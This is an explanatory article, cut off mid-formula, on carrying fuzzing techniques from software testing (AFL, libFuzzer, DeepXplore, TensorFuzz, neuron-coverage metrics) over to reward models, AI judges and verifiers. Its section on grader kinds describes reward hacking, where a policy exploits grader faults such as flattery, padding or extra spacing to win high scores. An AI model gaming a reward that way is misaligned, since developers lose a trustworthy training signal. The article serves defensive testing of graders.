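# Fuzzing reward models and other AI graders: what carries over from software testing

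## How fuzzers work and what an AI grader is

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on very large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and checking for failures. The name dates from 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that sends a stream of random characters to another program. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs drawn from a set that includes some the program does not expect. Attackers use fuzzing to find security holes, and Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft use it to try to find them first.

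An AI grader is also a piece of software. It takes an AI model's response and returns a score or a verdict. In training, those scores shape what the model learns, so a fault in the grader can become a fault in the model. Fuzzers have found many faults in image parsers and web browsers, and they might find faults in graders too. How well fuzzing carries over depends on the kind of grader and the part of the fuzzer.

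### The fuzzing loop

Two tools set the pattern for modern fuzzing. Zalewski (2014), in *(kind of) new tool*, announced American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, on a security mailing list; its continuation is AFL++. The other tool is libFuzzer, which belongs to the LLVM compiler project. According to its manual, LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the original authors have moved on to a newer fuzzer, Centipede, but the project still fixes important bugs. Leaving out some housekeeping, both tools run the loop that AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* sets out:

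1. Choose an input from the seed corpus, the store of inputs from which the fuzzer makes new ones.
2. Mutate it: flip some bits, add a small number to a few bytes, delete or duplicate a block, splice two stored inputs together.
3. Run the program on the result and record which parts of the code it exercises.
4. If the new input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the corpus.
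5. If the program crashed or hung, save the input and report it. Go back to the start.

What step 3 records is called coverage, and AFL measures it by jumps. When the compiler builds the program, it inserts a few extra instructions at each branch point to record the origin and destination of every jump as the program runs. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an old description of the original design, explains that recording these pairs distinguishes runs that visit the same points in a different order, such as A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E. AFL also keeps rough counts, so it treats a block running twice instead of once as new behavior but ignores a loop running 48 times instead of 47.

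A toy program in the libFuzzer manual shows what the loop gains. It reads a string of bytes and crashes on one particular beginning:

```
if the first byte is "H":
    if the second byte is "I":
        if the third byte is "!":
            crash
```

A random three-byte string has one chance in 256 × 256 × 256, or about one in 17 million, of being "HI!". The manual prints the log of a real run that started from an empty corpus. Input 144 was a single byte that reached new code, so it must have been "H", the only single byte that does. It didn't crash the program, so a tester who watched only for crashes would have discarded it, but libFuzzer stored it. Input 157 was two bytes long and reached more code, so it also began with "H". By input 1,696 the corpus also held "HI", and soon after input 1,832 libFuzzer mutated a stored input into "HI!", which crashed the program.

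If the fuzzer saves an input to its corpus each time it gets another byte right, it can guess one byte at a time. Three bytes then take roughly 256 + 256 + 256 tries, provided each try changes the right byte. Without the corpus, the fuzzer has to guess all three at once, which takes roughly 256 × 256 × 256 tries. Coverage is a little less effective than the log suggests, since libFuzzer by default also uses the values that the program compares to steer its mutations.

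The AFL document reports a comparison that isolates the effect better, using GNU patch, a utility that applies edits to files. The starting input, a dummy text file, exercised 156 blocks of code. Blind mutation over a comparable number of cycles raised that to 228. AFL's full method reached 1,765 and built a four-part edit file in a format the utility reads. Storing many inputs also mattered. Some earlier fuzzers kept only a single best input and tried to increase its coverage, and in these tests that greedy approach did hardly better than blind fuzzing.

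In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski gave AFL a file containing only the word "hello" and a program that expects JPEG images. When AFL set the first byte to the value that starts a JPEG file, the program still rejected the file but took a slightly different path through its code, so AFL kept the modified file. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL had produced a valid image that was blank, grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall.

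According to the same post, the trick fails when a program compares the input with a long password in a single step. A guess with fifteen of sixteen characters right then takes the same path through the program as a guess with none right, so the fuzzer has no partial progress to keep. Many AI graders contain such a step, including answer checkers that compare a model's whole final answer with a stored string.

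A fuzzer can also get past a parser by using a grammar, a set of rules for building inputs. Random bytes almost never form a valid MP3 file, as Manès and colleagues note, so feeding them to a music player mostly triggers error messages. Grammar-based generation starts with a symbol such as "expression" and keeps replacing symbols with one of the alternatives that the rules allow ("expression, operator, expression", or "number") until only literal text remains, for instance 3*(7+1). *Sample-Free Learning of Input Grammars for Comprehensive Software Fuzzing* (Gopinath, Mathis and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that works out the grammar from the program itself and then generates inputs from it. On parsers for web addresses, arithmetic and the data format JSON, between 73% and 78% of the tool's inputs were valid. For AFL, the figure ranged from 0% to about 50%, though that counts only the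 few dozen inputs AFL had stored for reaching new paths. The drawback of using a grammar is that it produces little beyond what its rules allow. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that AFL would probably be the better choice for a tester who wants malformed input.

### Three kinds of grader

In the later stages of training a language model, developers usually use reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to prompts, and a grader scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. There are three quite different kinds of grader.

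A reward model is a neural network that scores a response with a single number. Developers train it on preference data: pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the one that a person (or sometimes another model) preferred. They then typically freeze the reward model and train the policy, the model that writes the responses, to score highly on it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) write in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that reward models teach goals that are hard to specify directly, such as being helpful.

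An AI judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score a response or choose between two. It needs no task-specific training. It can score responses during another model's training, supply the preferences used to train a reward model, or grade a finished model's answers in an evaluation.

A verifier is a program that checks a response by rule. For example, an answer matcher compares the last number in a solution with the known result, a validator checks the format, and a test suite runs the code the policy has written. Verifiers suit mathematics and programming, where results can be checked, and they often return only pass or fail.

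With a verifier, it is plain what a wrong verdict would be. A reward model's scores need more care, because of how developers train it. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the network so that this formula gives a high probability to the responses people preferred in the data.

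The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the order of the responses, so a single score can't be too high or too low on its own. A reward model makes an error when it ranks a worse response to a prompt above a better one, or when it ranks them correctly but gets the gap badly wrong. A test case therefore needs at least two responses to the same prompt and some reason to think one of them should score higher.

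Wang and colleagues found a scoring error that is hard to dispute. Skywork-V2-8B, a Bradley–Terry reward model that topped a leading benchmark at the time, often gave a response a higher score when it was rewritten with three spaces between words instead of one. In one batch of political questions, the average gain was 0.41. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means a 60% probability of preferring the badly spaced version.

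A false positive is a wrong or bad response that a grader accepts or scores highly. Reward hacking is when a policy exploits a false positive to get a high score without doing what the developers built the grader to reward. Wang and colleagues' paper gives the examples of flattery, padding and answers that are more convincing but no more accurate. A false positive is a property of the grader, so it exists whether or not any policy finds it. Some false positives may be gibberish that no policy would write, and those could well be harmless. By testing the grader in advance, developers could repair its faults without needing a training run to discover them.

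### What a fuzzer needs in order to test a grader

A fuzzer has three parts, and anyone fuzzing a grader has to supply all of them. The input generator makes the test cases. The feedback signal, which is code coverage in AFL and libFuzzer, determines which test cases to keep and mutate further. The oracle determines whether the behaviour on an input is wrong, which in the basic setup means checking for a crash.

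The input generator looks like the easiest part to carry over. A grader's input is text, usually a prompt and a response, and text can be produced or altered in many ways, from deleting single characters to asking a language model for a rewrite. Flipping bits at random would be a poor choice for most graders because it would rarely produce meaningful text, much as it would rarely produce a valid MP3 file. Speed is a more serious concern. The AFL++ documentation recommends more than 500 runs a second and warns that below 100 a job will probably take very long. LLVM's documentation also recommends that the code under test be as deterministic as possible. An AI judge that writes out its reasoning before each verdict is slow, and it may well reach a different verdict the next time it sees the same input.

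Code coverage is less useful for fuzzing a neural grader than for fuzzing a JPEG decoder. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains why. A basic neural network is a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every element. The code that runs it has branches, but many of them depend on the size of the matrices and hardly any on the numbers inside. Two different inputs will often run the same lines and take the same branches, and the grader separates good responses from bad ones entirely through arithmetic. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on image classifiers and other networks, and for most of them one randomly chosen input was enough to reach 100%.

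In the toy program, this would be like the first input running all the code, leaving the fuzzer no reason to store any later input. AFL would still detect some differences between inputs to a reward model, because a longer response means larger matrices and more iterations of some loops. But a corpus of responses that differ in length would reveal little about how the model scores responses. The obvious fix is to record which of the network's units an input activates, which is the idea behind neuron coverage. Experiments are needed to tell whether that measures anything useful.

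None of this applies to verifiers. A test suite or an answer matcher is an ordinary program with branches, so AFL-style coverage works on it as it does on any parser, except for comparisons that the program makes in one step.

The lack of a crash, however, is a problem for all three kinds of grader. Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect on a given input. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, class the crash as an implicit oracle. It requires no knowledge of what the program is for, because a crash is a fault in nearly any program. That is why fuzzing could spread so widely with so little adaptation. Even in software testing, some faults don't cause a crash, since a program can corrupt its own memory and carry on to a wrong result. To catch such faults, testers use sanitizers, which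 are checks that the compiler builds into a program to abort the run as soon as an illegal memory access occurs.

No sanitizer detects a wrong score. When a reward model scores the worse of two essays higher, it still returns an ordinary number. If a verifier crashes on odd input, a fuzzer will find that, but a verifier that accepts a wrong answer exits normally, just as it does when it accepts a right one. Barr and colleagues quote an old description of "non-testable programs" as programs that people write to find out an answer they do not already have. Reward models fit this description fairly well. If developers had a practical and reliable way to tell which of two responses is better, they would train the policy on that instead of a reward model.

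### Two substitutes for a crash

Differential testing runs two or more systems on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault, so the tester doesn't need to know the right output in advance. For example, a tester can compile one program with two C compilers and compare what the compiled programs print. The method transfers fairly easily to graders. If the reference answer is "1/2" and one answer matcher accepts "0.5" while another rejects it, the disagreement suggests a fault in at least one of them.

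However, the disagreement doesn't show which system is wrong, and the comparison can't reveal faults that the systems share. Shared faults could be a severe problem for reward models. If two of them learned from similar preference data, and the people who supplied the data liked long answers, both models may well give long answers higher scores and agree perfectly. Comparing different kinds of system helps. For the triple spaces, Wang and colleagues compared the reward model with an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose the normally spaced version in nearly every pair. A human reader can see at a glance that the judge is right about the spacing, but might have to do some work to decide between two long answers to a medical question.

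Metamorphic testing needs only one system. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks that the new output relates to the old one as it should, without knowing the right output for either input. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method, and one of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the two ends and run the program again. The tester can also pick a point along the returned route and ask for the two halves separately, since their lengths must add up to the whole. In a small example with a planted error, the program returned a plausible distance of 34, and these extra queries exposed the error.

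Such relations are easy to think of for graders. An AI judge should pick the same winner when the two responses swap positions in its prompt. A reward model should not raise a score because someone has tripled the spaces in a response. If a grader's output varies from run to run, as a judge's may, an exact comparison is too strict. Barr and colleagues describe statistical versions of the method for such cases.

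Passing the checks proves little by itself. A route finder that returned zero for every query would satisfy both of Chen and colleagues' relations, and a reward model that gave all responses the same score would pass any test of the form "this change should make no difference". The relation also has to be true, which is harder to ensure for language than for distances. Swapping the ends of a route provably leaves its length unchanged, but rewording an answer may make it clearer without changing its meaning. The tester would then wrongly record a fault when the reward model correctly raises the score.

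## Demonstrations of neural-network fuzzers: DeepXplore and TensorFuzz

DeepXplore (2017) and TensorFuzz (2018) were early attempts to replace code coverage with a measurement of what happens inside a neural network. Both tested networks that are tiny by current standards, and later researchers proposed many other coverage measures. But each tool is a complete fuzzer with a concrete design to try on a reward model.

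### Neuron coverage

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the outputs of earlier neurons and passes it on. Pei and colleagues treat a neuron as the counterpart of a block of code. A neuron whose output is zero has no influence on the later layers, so they regard it as unexercised. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input:

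NCov(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Here T is the set of test inputs, N is the set of neurons, and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. In Pei and colleagues' toy network, a picture of a red car pushes five of the eight neurons above a threshold of 0, so coverage is 62.5%. A second picture raises coverage only if it activates at least one of the other three.

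DeepXplore argues for neuron coverage with an example. Suppose one neuron responds to noses and another to the color red, and the network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Few photographs activate both neurons strongly, so a random test set will probably lack a picture of a red-nosed clown, which would expose the error. But the example doesn't quite support neuron coverage, because the measure counts neurons one at a time. Pictures of an ordinary face and a red car would together cover both neurons, even if the test set had no clown.

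Pei and colleagues also checked whether the neurons an image activates depend on what it shows. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, a typical image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46.

A neuron coverage figure depends heavily on the threshold and means little without it. Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, through three classifiers and got neuron coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%. They used a threshold of 0.75 and, where necessary, first rescaled a layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1, so that a neuron counted as active if its output was high compared with the rest of its layer on the same input. Odena and Goodfellow cite Sun, Huang and Kroening, who reached nearly 100% on an MNIST classifier with 25 randomly chosen images. The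 networks differed, and the rule for activation probably did too, since Odena and Goodfellow describe the measure with a threshold of zero.

### How DeepXplore searches

As its oracle, DeepXplore uses differential testing on several networks built for the same task, usually three. To find inputs on which they disagree, it uses gradient ascent, which has no counterpart in AFL. AFL has to change a byte and run the program to learn what the change does. The output of a neural network varies smoothly with its input, so calculus can tell for every pixel at once whether brightening it would raise or lower a given output, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the gradient. DeepXplore repeatedly moves the input a short way along the gradient of this objective:

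Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x), with the sum over all networks k other than j

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, the class all the networks gave the original input. Network j is the one DeepXplore tries to make disagree with the others. f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test input has activated yet, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms of the objective.

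Suppose three networks each give a photograph a 0.9 probability of being a car, and λ₁ is 1. Without the neuron term, the objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a change to the image lowers network j's probability to 0.3 and the other two only to 0.8, the objective rises to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3. The λ₂ term, which is the coverage part, favors changes that would activate the unused neuron, whether or not they help make the networks disagree.

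The search runs as follows:

1. Take a seed input that all the networks put in the same class, and pick network j at random.
2. Pick an unactivated neuron and compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the input.
3. Adjust the gradient so that the next step will leave the input valid.
4. Multiply the adjusted gradient by a step size and add the result to the input.
5. If network j now disagrees with the others, save the input, record the neurons it activated and move to the next seed. If not, go back to step 2.

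DeepXplore stops when neuron coverage reaches a target that the tester has set.

Step 3 matters because unconstrained gradient ascent can change any pixel in any direction, which may produce an image that no camera would. Pei and colleagues therefore allow only a few kinds of change. Under the lighting rule, all pixels become brighter or darker by the same amount, with the direction set by the average of the gradient. Other rules confine the change to one small rectangle, to imitate something covering part of the lens, or to several tiny dark patches that imitate dirt. For Android apps, DeepXplore may add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, but may not delete any, so the app keeps working.

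These rules also make the oracle more trustworthy, because slightly darkening a picture of a road doesn't change where the road bends. One driving network in the paper steered left on a photograph of a road but right, into the guardrail, on a darker copy. A person can see that the second answer is wrong without consulting the other networks.

### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three on each of five datasets: MNIST digits, ImageNet photographs, road images from a self-driving car challenge, PDF files and Android apps. The PDF and Android networks were malware detectors. The networks ranged in size from 52 to 94,059 neurons. With 2,000 seed inputs per network, DeepXplore found about 24,500 disagreements in total, ranging from 789 for one of the PDF detectors to 2,000 for each of the three Android detectors. Finding a disagreement took less than a second on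 average on a laptop.

Those totals show that gradient ascent is good at finding inputs on which networks disagree, but they don't show whether neuron coverage contributed anything. In an experiment that bears on this question, Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on MNIST three times without the coverage term (λ₂ = 0) and three times with it (λ₂ = 1).

| Run | Disagreements, off → on | Average distance from seed, off → on | Neuron coverage, off → on |
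|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4% → 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7% → 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9% → 70.2% |

The coverage term reduced the number of disagreements by between 10% and 14% and raised coverage by little more than one percentage point. Pei and colleagues consider the tradeoff worthwhile. They argue that a raw count can include many near-copies of one fault, and that the greater distance shows that the inputs became more diverse.

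But the distance they report is between each generated image and its own seed, measured as the sum of the changes to all the pixels, not between the generated images. Outside the illustrations, their image experiments also used only the lighting rule, which shifts every pixel equally, so a greater distance means little more than a larger change in the digits' brightness. It's hard to see why that should expose a different kind of fault. Later studies of image classifiers were even less favorable. For example, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure*, found that raising neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects.

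### Nearest-neighbour coverage in TensorFuzz

TensorFuzz is closer to AFL. It keeps a corpus, mutates stored inputs at random and does not use gradients. Odena and Goodfellow replace code coverage with activations, the list of numbers that a chosen set of neurons produces on an input.

TensorFuzz treats the network's activations on an input as a point in space and finds the nearest point already in the corpus. If the Euclidean distance between the two is greater than some amount L, the fuzzer keeps the new input. This is a compromise between two simpler measures. If every new list of activations counted as new coverage, the fuzzer would store nearly everything and get no guidance, because the activations for almost any two inputs differ in some decimal place. Neuron coverage has the opposite fault, since a few dozen images may be enough to reach full coverage.

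Imagine a network with only two neurons of interest, a corpus holding one input with activations (0, 0), and L = 1. Four mutated inputs arrive in turn:

| Input | Activations | Nearest stored point | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.3) | (0, 0) | 0.67 | discard |
| B | (0.8, 0.9) | (0, 0) | 1.20 | keep |
| C | (1.5, 0.5) | B | 0.81 | discard |
| D | (2.0, 1.2) | B | 1.24 | keep |

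Input C is 1.58 away from the starting point, but the fuzzer discards it because B already covers that region. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 would have reached 100% at B, and no later input could have raised it. Nearest-neighbour coverage can still increase after B, so the fuzzer can move outward from B to D, as libFuzzer moved from "H" to "HI".

The tester has to choose L carefully, because at 0.5 the fuzzer would keep all four inputs and at 3 it would keep none. The fuzzer can detect that an input is new, but it can't calculate what share of the network's behavior the corpus has reached, because there is no total to measure against. This measure can therefore guide a search, but it can't serve as an adequacy criterion, a rule for when testing is thorough enough.

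Odena and Goodfellow rarely needed all the activations. They often got good results from the logits alone, which are the raw class scores that a classifier turns into probabilities, or from the layer just before. When choosing the next input to mutate, TensorFuzz favors recent additions. An input stored one time step later than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. *DeepHunter* (2019), which describes a rival fuzzer, reports that diversity matters more than recency when choosing inputs. TensorFuzz mutates images by adding random noise, with an optional limit on the total change, and text by deleting, inserting or replacing one character at a random place. The tester supplies a function that flags the unwanted outcome.

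### The three TensorFuzz experiments

Odena and Goodfellow first used TensorFuzz to look for numerical errors. They trained a small MNIST classifier to 98% accuracy, then had the fuzzer search for images that made the network produce "not a number", the value a computer returns for operations such as zero divided by zero. None of the MNIST images did this. TensorFuzz found such an image in all 10 runs, while random search found none in 10 runs of 100,000 samples each.

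TensorFuzz introduced the fault deliberately, by writing the loss function (the formula for the network's error in training) in a numerically unsafe way. "Not a number" is also about as close to a crash as a neural network gets, so the experiment avoided the oracle problem. But it does show one case in which a fuzzer has an advantage over gradient ascent, because no ordinary number is closer to "not a number" than any other, so there is no gradient to follow.

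The feedback signal may also have made this fault easier to find. Unsafe loss functions typically fail when the logits become extreme and a probability rounds to zero. If the fuzzer was storing inputs with unfamiliar logits, it was already moving toward extreme ones.

For the next test, they trained a classifier with 32-bit numbers and then cut its weights and activations to 16 bits, a common way to reduce the computing resources a network needs. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. TensorFuzz then mutated test images, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, and found a disagreement for about 70% of the images it started from. Random search found none with the same number of mutations. They had not planted this fault. The comparison needs no human judge because any disagreement shows that the lower precision changed an answer.

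The experiment most similar to fuzzing a grader used text. Odena and Goodfellow trained a small language model to continue Shakespeare one character at a time, then fuzzed the opening text. They searched for openings that made the model repeat a word too often or produce one of ten blacklisted words. They measured coverage using the model's internal state after it had read the opening. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of the ten words, and random search got one. Both methods also got the model to repeat words too often. They ran each method only once, so some of the gap could be luck.

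Random search is a weak baseline in all three experiments. Odena and Goodfellow describe it only briefly, and if it always mutated the original seeds, it could never build on earlier changes. TensorFuzz could then have done better simply because it kept a corpus, regardless of how it decided what to store. A stricter test would let both methods build on earlier mutations but have one of them choose at random which to store. The version Odena and Goodfellow published in 2019 with Catherine Olsson and David Andersen addresses another weakness by reporting broken loss functions that nobody had planted for the experiment, found in popular GitHub repositories.

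Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners*, ran the stricter kind of test. The systems they tested combine a neural network with explicit reasoning. In one task, the network reads handwritten digits and operators, and a program does the arithmetic. Every method used the same starting inputs and mutations, had 256 tries per input, and kept eight candidates from each round. The methods differed only in how they chose those eight.

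With feedback in the style of TensorFuzz, an average of 6.1% of the tests exposed a failure, against 3.2% for random choice. TensorFuzz's feedback did better than random choice in five of the nine combinations of task and system and worse in the other four. Wen and colleagues also tried a simpler signal, the highest score the system gave to any wrong answer minus the score it gave to the right one. Choosing candidates by that margin alone exposed failures in about 15% of tests and beat TensorFuzz's feedback in all nine combinations. If a tester can measure how close a system is to a mistake, looking for unfamiliar activations seems an indirect way to find one.

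### Making inputs for a reward model

*A Whitebox Solution for Blackbox-Like Behaviors*, a 2019 commentary on DeepXplore, predicted that researchers would improve on DeepXplore's metrics but that its framework, which combines an activation-based coverage measure with a constrained search to increase coverage, would probably last. No published study seems to have applied DeepXplore or TensorFuzz to a reward model, so we can only infer how well that framework would work there.

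DeepXplore's input generator is the hardest part to apply to reward models. A reward model takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector, and the gradient with respect to that vector is easy to compute. But a small step along the gradient almost always ends at a vector that belongs to no token. Small steps work for images because a pixel value of 120 can become 121, but the vocabulary has no token halfway between "safe" and "harmless". Rounding to the nearest real token often gives back the original token.

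The Android detectors posed a similar problem, because their inputs were 545,333 features that an app either has or lacks. DeepXplore handled this by using the gradient to choose which features to add. A fuzzer for reward models could similarly use the gradient to shortlist token replacements, then run the reward model on each to measure the actual change in score.

Keeping the text valid would be harder than finding replacements. Adding an entry to an app's manifest leaves the app working as before, but changing one token in a text can turn a dose of 5 mg into 50 mg, and the reward model should then lower its score. The safe changes to a text are mostly rewordings, which alter many tokens at once. Pei and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the gradient can't be computed accurately for many realistic changes to an image, such as added snow or rain. Rewording a paragraph is more like those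 changes than like dimming the lights in an image, so its gradient would probably be hard to compute too.

TensorFuzz's text mutations would work on a reward model unchanged, but they would mostly produce typing errors. Typing errors make a response slightly worse, so a lower score would not be evidence of a fault, though a higher score could be.

A language model could write the test responses instead. The method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) builds a response one token at a time, using the outputs of a language model and the reward model under test. The language model should keep the text readable while the reward model steers the text toward a failure. This method doesn't need a coverage measure.

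### Activations as feedback

A tester who can read a reward model's neuron outputs can compute either coverage measure, but must first decide how to handle multiple values per neuron, which matters less for images. Most reward models are language models with a different final layer, and they compute an output for every neuron at every token, so a 300-token response gives 300 values per neuron. If a single value above the threshold makes a neuron count as active, longer responses will tend to have higher coverage, and the corpus may fill up with them. Using only the values at the last token would avoid this.

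Nearest-neighbour coverage is also less useful for reward models when it is measured on the model's outputs, which is the most convenient way to measure it. A digit classifier has ten logits, but a reward model has only the score. If scores run from −10 to 10 and L is 0.5, the corpus can never hold more than 40 responses, because their scores must all differ by more than 0.5. Some of those responses would count as new only because they answered different prompts, since the overall level of the scores for a prompt is arbitrary.

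The layer before the score has thousands of dimensions, so activations there can differ in many ways. But a recipe and a piece of legal advice probably produce very different activations, and the fuzzer could go on collecting new topics without finding any new kind of error. Comparing activations only among responses to the same prompt would remove some of that difference. Experiments would be needed to show whether the remaining novelty has any connection with wrong scores.

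### Disagreement without classes

DeepXplore saves an input when one network classifies it differently from the others. A reward model outputs a score rather than a class, so a tester can't look for a change of class. If an edit lowers a response's score from 3.1 to 2.6, the drop may be correct. The driving networks also returned a number, the steering angle, but an angle has a fixed meaning, so a tester can decide how large a difference would be dangerous. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025) applies coverage-guided fuzzing to networks that control nerve stimulation. These networks don't output classes either, but a failure is any stimulation that breaks a stated safety limit. Nobody can state such a limit for reward scores, because no score is wrong in itself.

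A boundary reappears when the test case is a pair of responses. Write Δ_k for the score that reward model k gives response A minus the score it gives response B. The sign of Δ_k shows which response the model ranks higher, and σ(Δ_k) is its Bradley–Terry probability of preferring A. DeepXplore's objective then becomes

Σ σ(Δ_k) − λ₁ · σ(Δ_j) + λ₂ · f_n, with the sum over all reward models k other than j

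Suppose three reward models each score A higher than B by 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability of preferring A. With λ₁ = 1 and no coverage term, the objective is 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.73 = 0.73. Editing A then changes the gaps to 1, 0.8 and −0.2, and the probabilities to 73%, 69% and 45%. The objective rises to 0.73 + 0.69 − 0.45 = 0.97, and the third model now ranks B higher. The search should start from pairs with a clear gap, since a nearly tied pair can flip after a trivial edit.

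This version still needs several comparable reward models, and that requirement is stricter than it was for digit classifiers. If one classifier labels an image 3 and another labels it 8, at least one is wrong. But if developers trained one reward model to favor helpful answers and another to favor cautious ones, the two may rank a pair of responses differently without either being faulty.

Models that are too alike cause the opposite problem, because DeepXplore may find no disagreement between them. Pei and colleagues tested pairs of small digit classifiers whose training sets differed by varying numbers of images. DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps when the sets differed by one image out of 60,000, but needed 257 steps on average when they differed by 10,000. Pei and colleagues thought it unlikely that all the networks under test would make the same mistake, because developers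 mostly build them independently. That assumption is riskier for reward models, which may share a base model or preference data.

The 16-bit experiment is the easiest to repeat on a reward model. A developer who compresses a reward model to save memory can fuzz pairs of responses until the full and compressed versions rank a pair differently. If the full version gave the two responses clearly different scores, the compressed version has a fault, and nobody has to decide which response is better. This test can't find errors the reward model made before compression.

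## Studies of whether neuron coverage predicts faults in image classifiers

A fuzzer that keeps inputs because they produce new activations relies on the assumption that inputs with higher coverage expose more faults. Most researchers who tested this assumption used image classifiers, since test images have known labels and errors are easy to count. Their results are mostly negative. But software testers also disagree about how well coverage predicts faults in ordinary programs, so a weak correlation isn't unique to neural networks.

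### The dispute over code coverage

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) assembled 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs. They measured how much of the code each suite ran, then planted small faults in the programs and counted how many each suite caught. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted the number of faults caught no better than simple ones.

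The suites being compared need equal numbers of tests because a suite of 1,000 tests will nearly always run more code and catch more faults than a suite of 10. If the sizes were mixed, coverage and fault detection would rise together even if coverage were useless for choosing tests. Comparing suites of equal size is also closer to the tester's practical problem, because someone with time for 100 tests has to choose which 100 to run.

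Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, studied fuzzers instead of fixed test suites. They ran 10 fuzzers for 23 hours on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between the code a fuzzer reached and the number of bugs it found, but ranking the fuzzers by coverage did not agree strongly with ranking them by bugs. These findings are compatible because coverage can correlate strongly with bugs over a wide range and still be a poor guide to which of two fuzzers with similar coverage finds more.

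Neural network researchers have drawn on both sides of this dispute. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, treat the link between code coverage and software quality as well established and ask whether a similar link exists for neural networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite Inozemtseva and Holmes and present their own negative result as a parallel.

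Code coverage has one solid argument behind it, whatever the correlations: a test can't expose a bug in a line of code that it never runs. The argument is much weaker for neurons. Yan and colleagues point out that running a new statement usually means using a new piece of the program's functionality, but a network's behavior may depend on the whole pattern of activations rather than on whether any single neuron is on.

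### Refinements of neuron coverage

Plain neuron coverage records only whether a neuron's output ever exceeded a threshold. Ma and colleagues' tool DeepGauge introduced several refinements that first record each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data. Let N be the number of neurons, U the number that some test input pushes above their training maximum, and L the number that some test input pushes below their training minimum.

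- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections. It is the number of sections that test inputs reach, divided by k × N.
- Boundary coverage is (U + L) / 2N.
- Strong activation coverage is U / N.
- Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test input.

Suppose a network has two neurons whose outputs both ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and two test inputs produce the outputs (3, 12) and (7, 5). With k = 5, each neuron's range is divided into five sections of width 2. The first neuron reaches two sections and the second reaches one, since 12 is outside its range, so k-multisection coverage is 3/10, or 30%. Boundary coverage is 1/4 and strong activation coverage is 1/2. Plain neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 reaches 100% on the first input alone.

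Other criteria concern how neurons in neighboring layers affect each other. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one that checks whether a change in one neuron's sign by itself changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that measures these criteria and the DeepGauge ones.

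Surprise coverage compares a test input with the training data. In one version, the surprise of an input x is

surprise(x) = d_same / d_other

where d_same is the distance from the activations on x to those of the nearest training input in the class the network predicts, and d_other is the distance to the nearest training input in any other class. If the network labels an image a 3 but its activations are 4 units from the nearest training 3 and 5 units from the nearest training 8, the surprise is 0.8. A familiar-looking 3 would score far lower. Surprise coverage then divides a range of surprise values into buckets and counts how many the test inputs fill.

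Neural Coverage, or NLC, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses no threshold, sections or buckets. For a layer with m neurons, it is

NLC_layer = (1 / m²) · Σ |cov(n_i, n_j)|, with the sum over all pairs of neurons i and j in the layer

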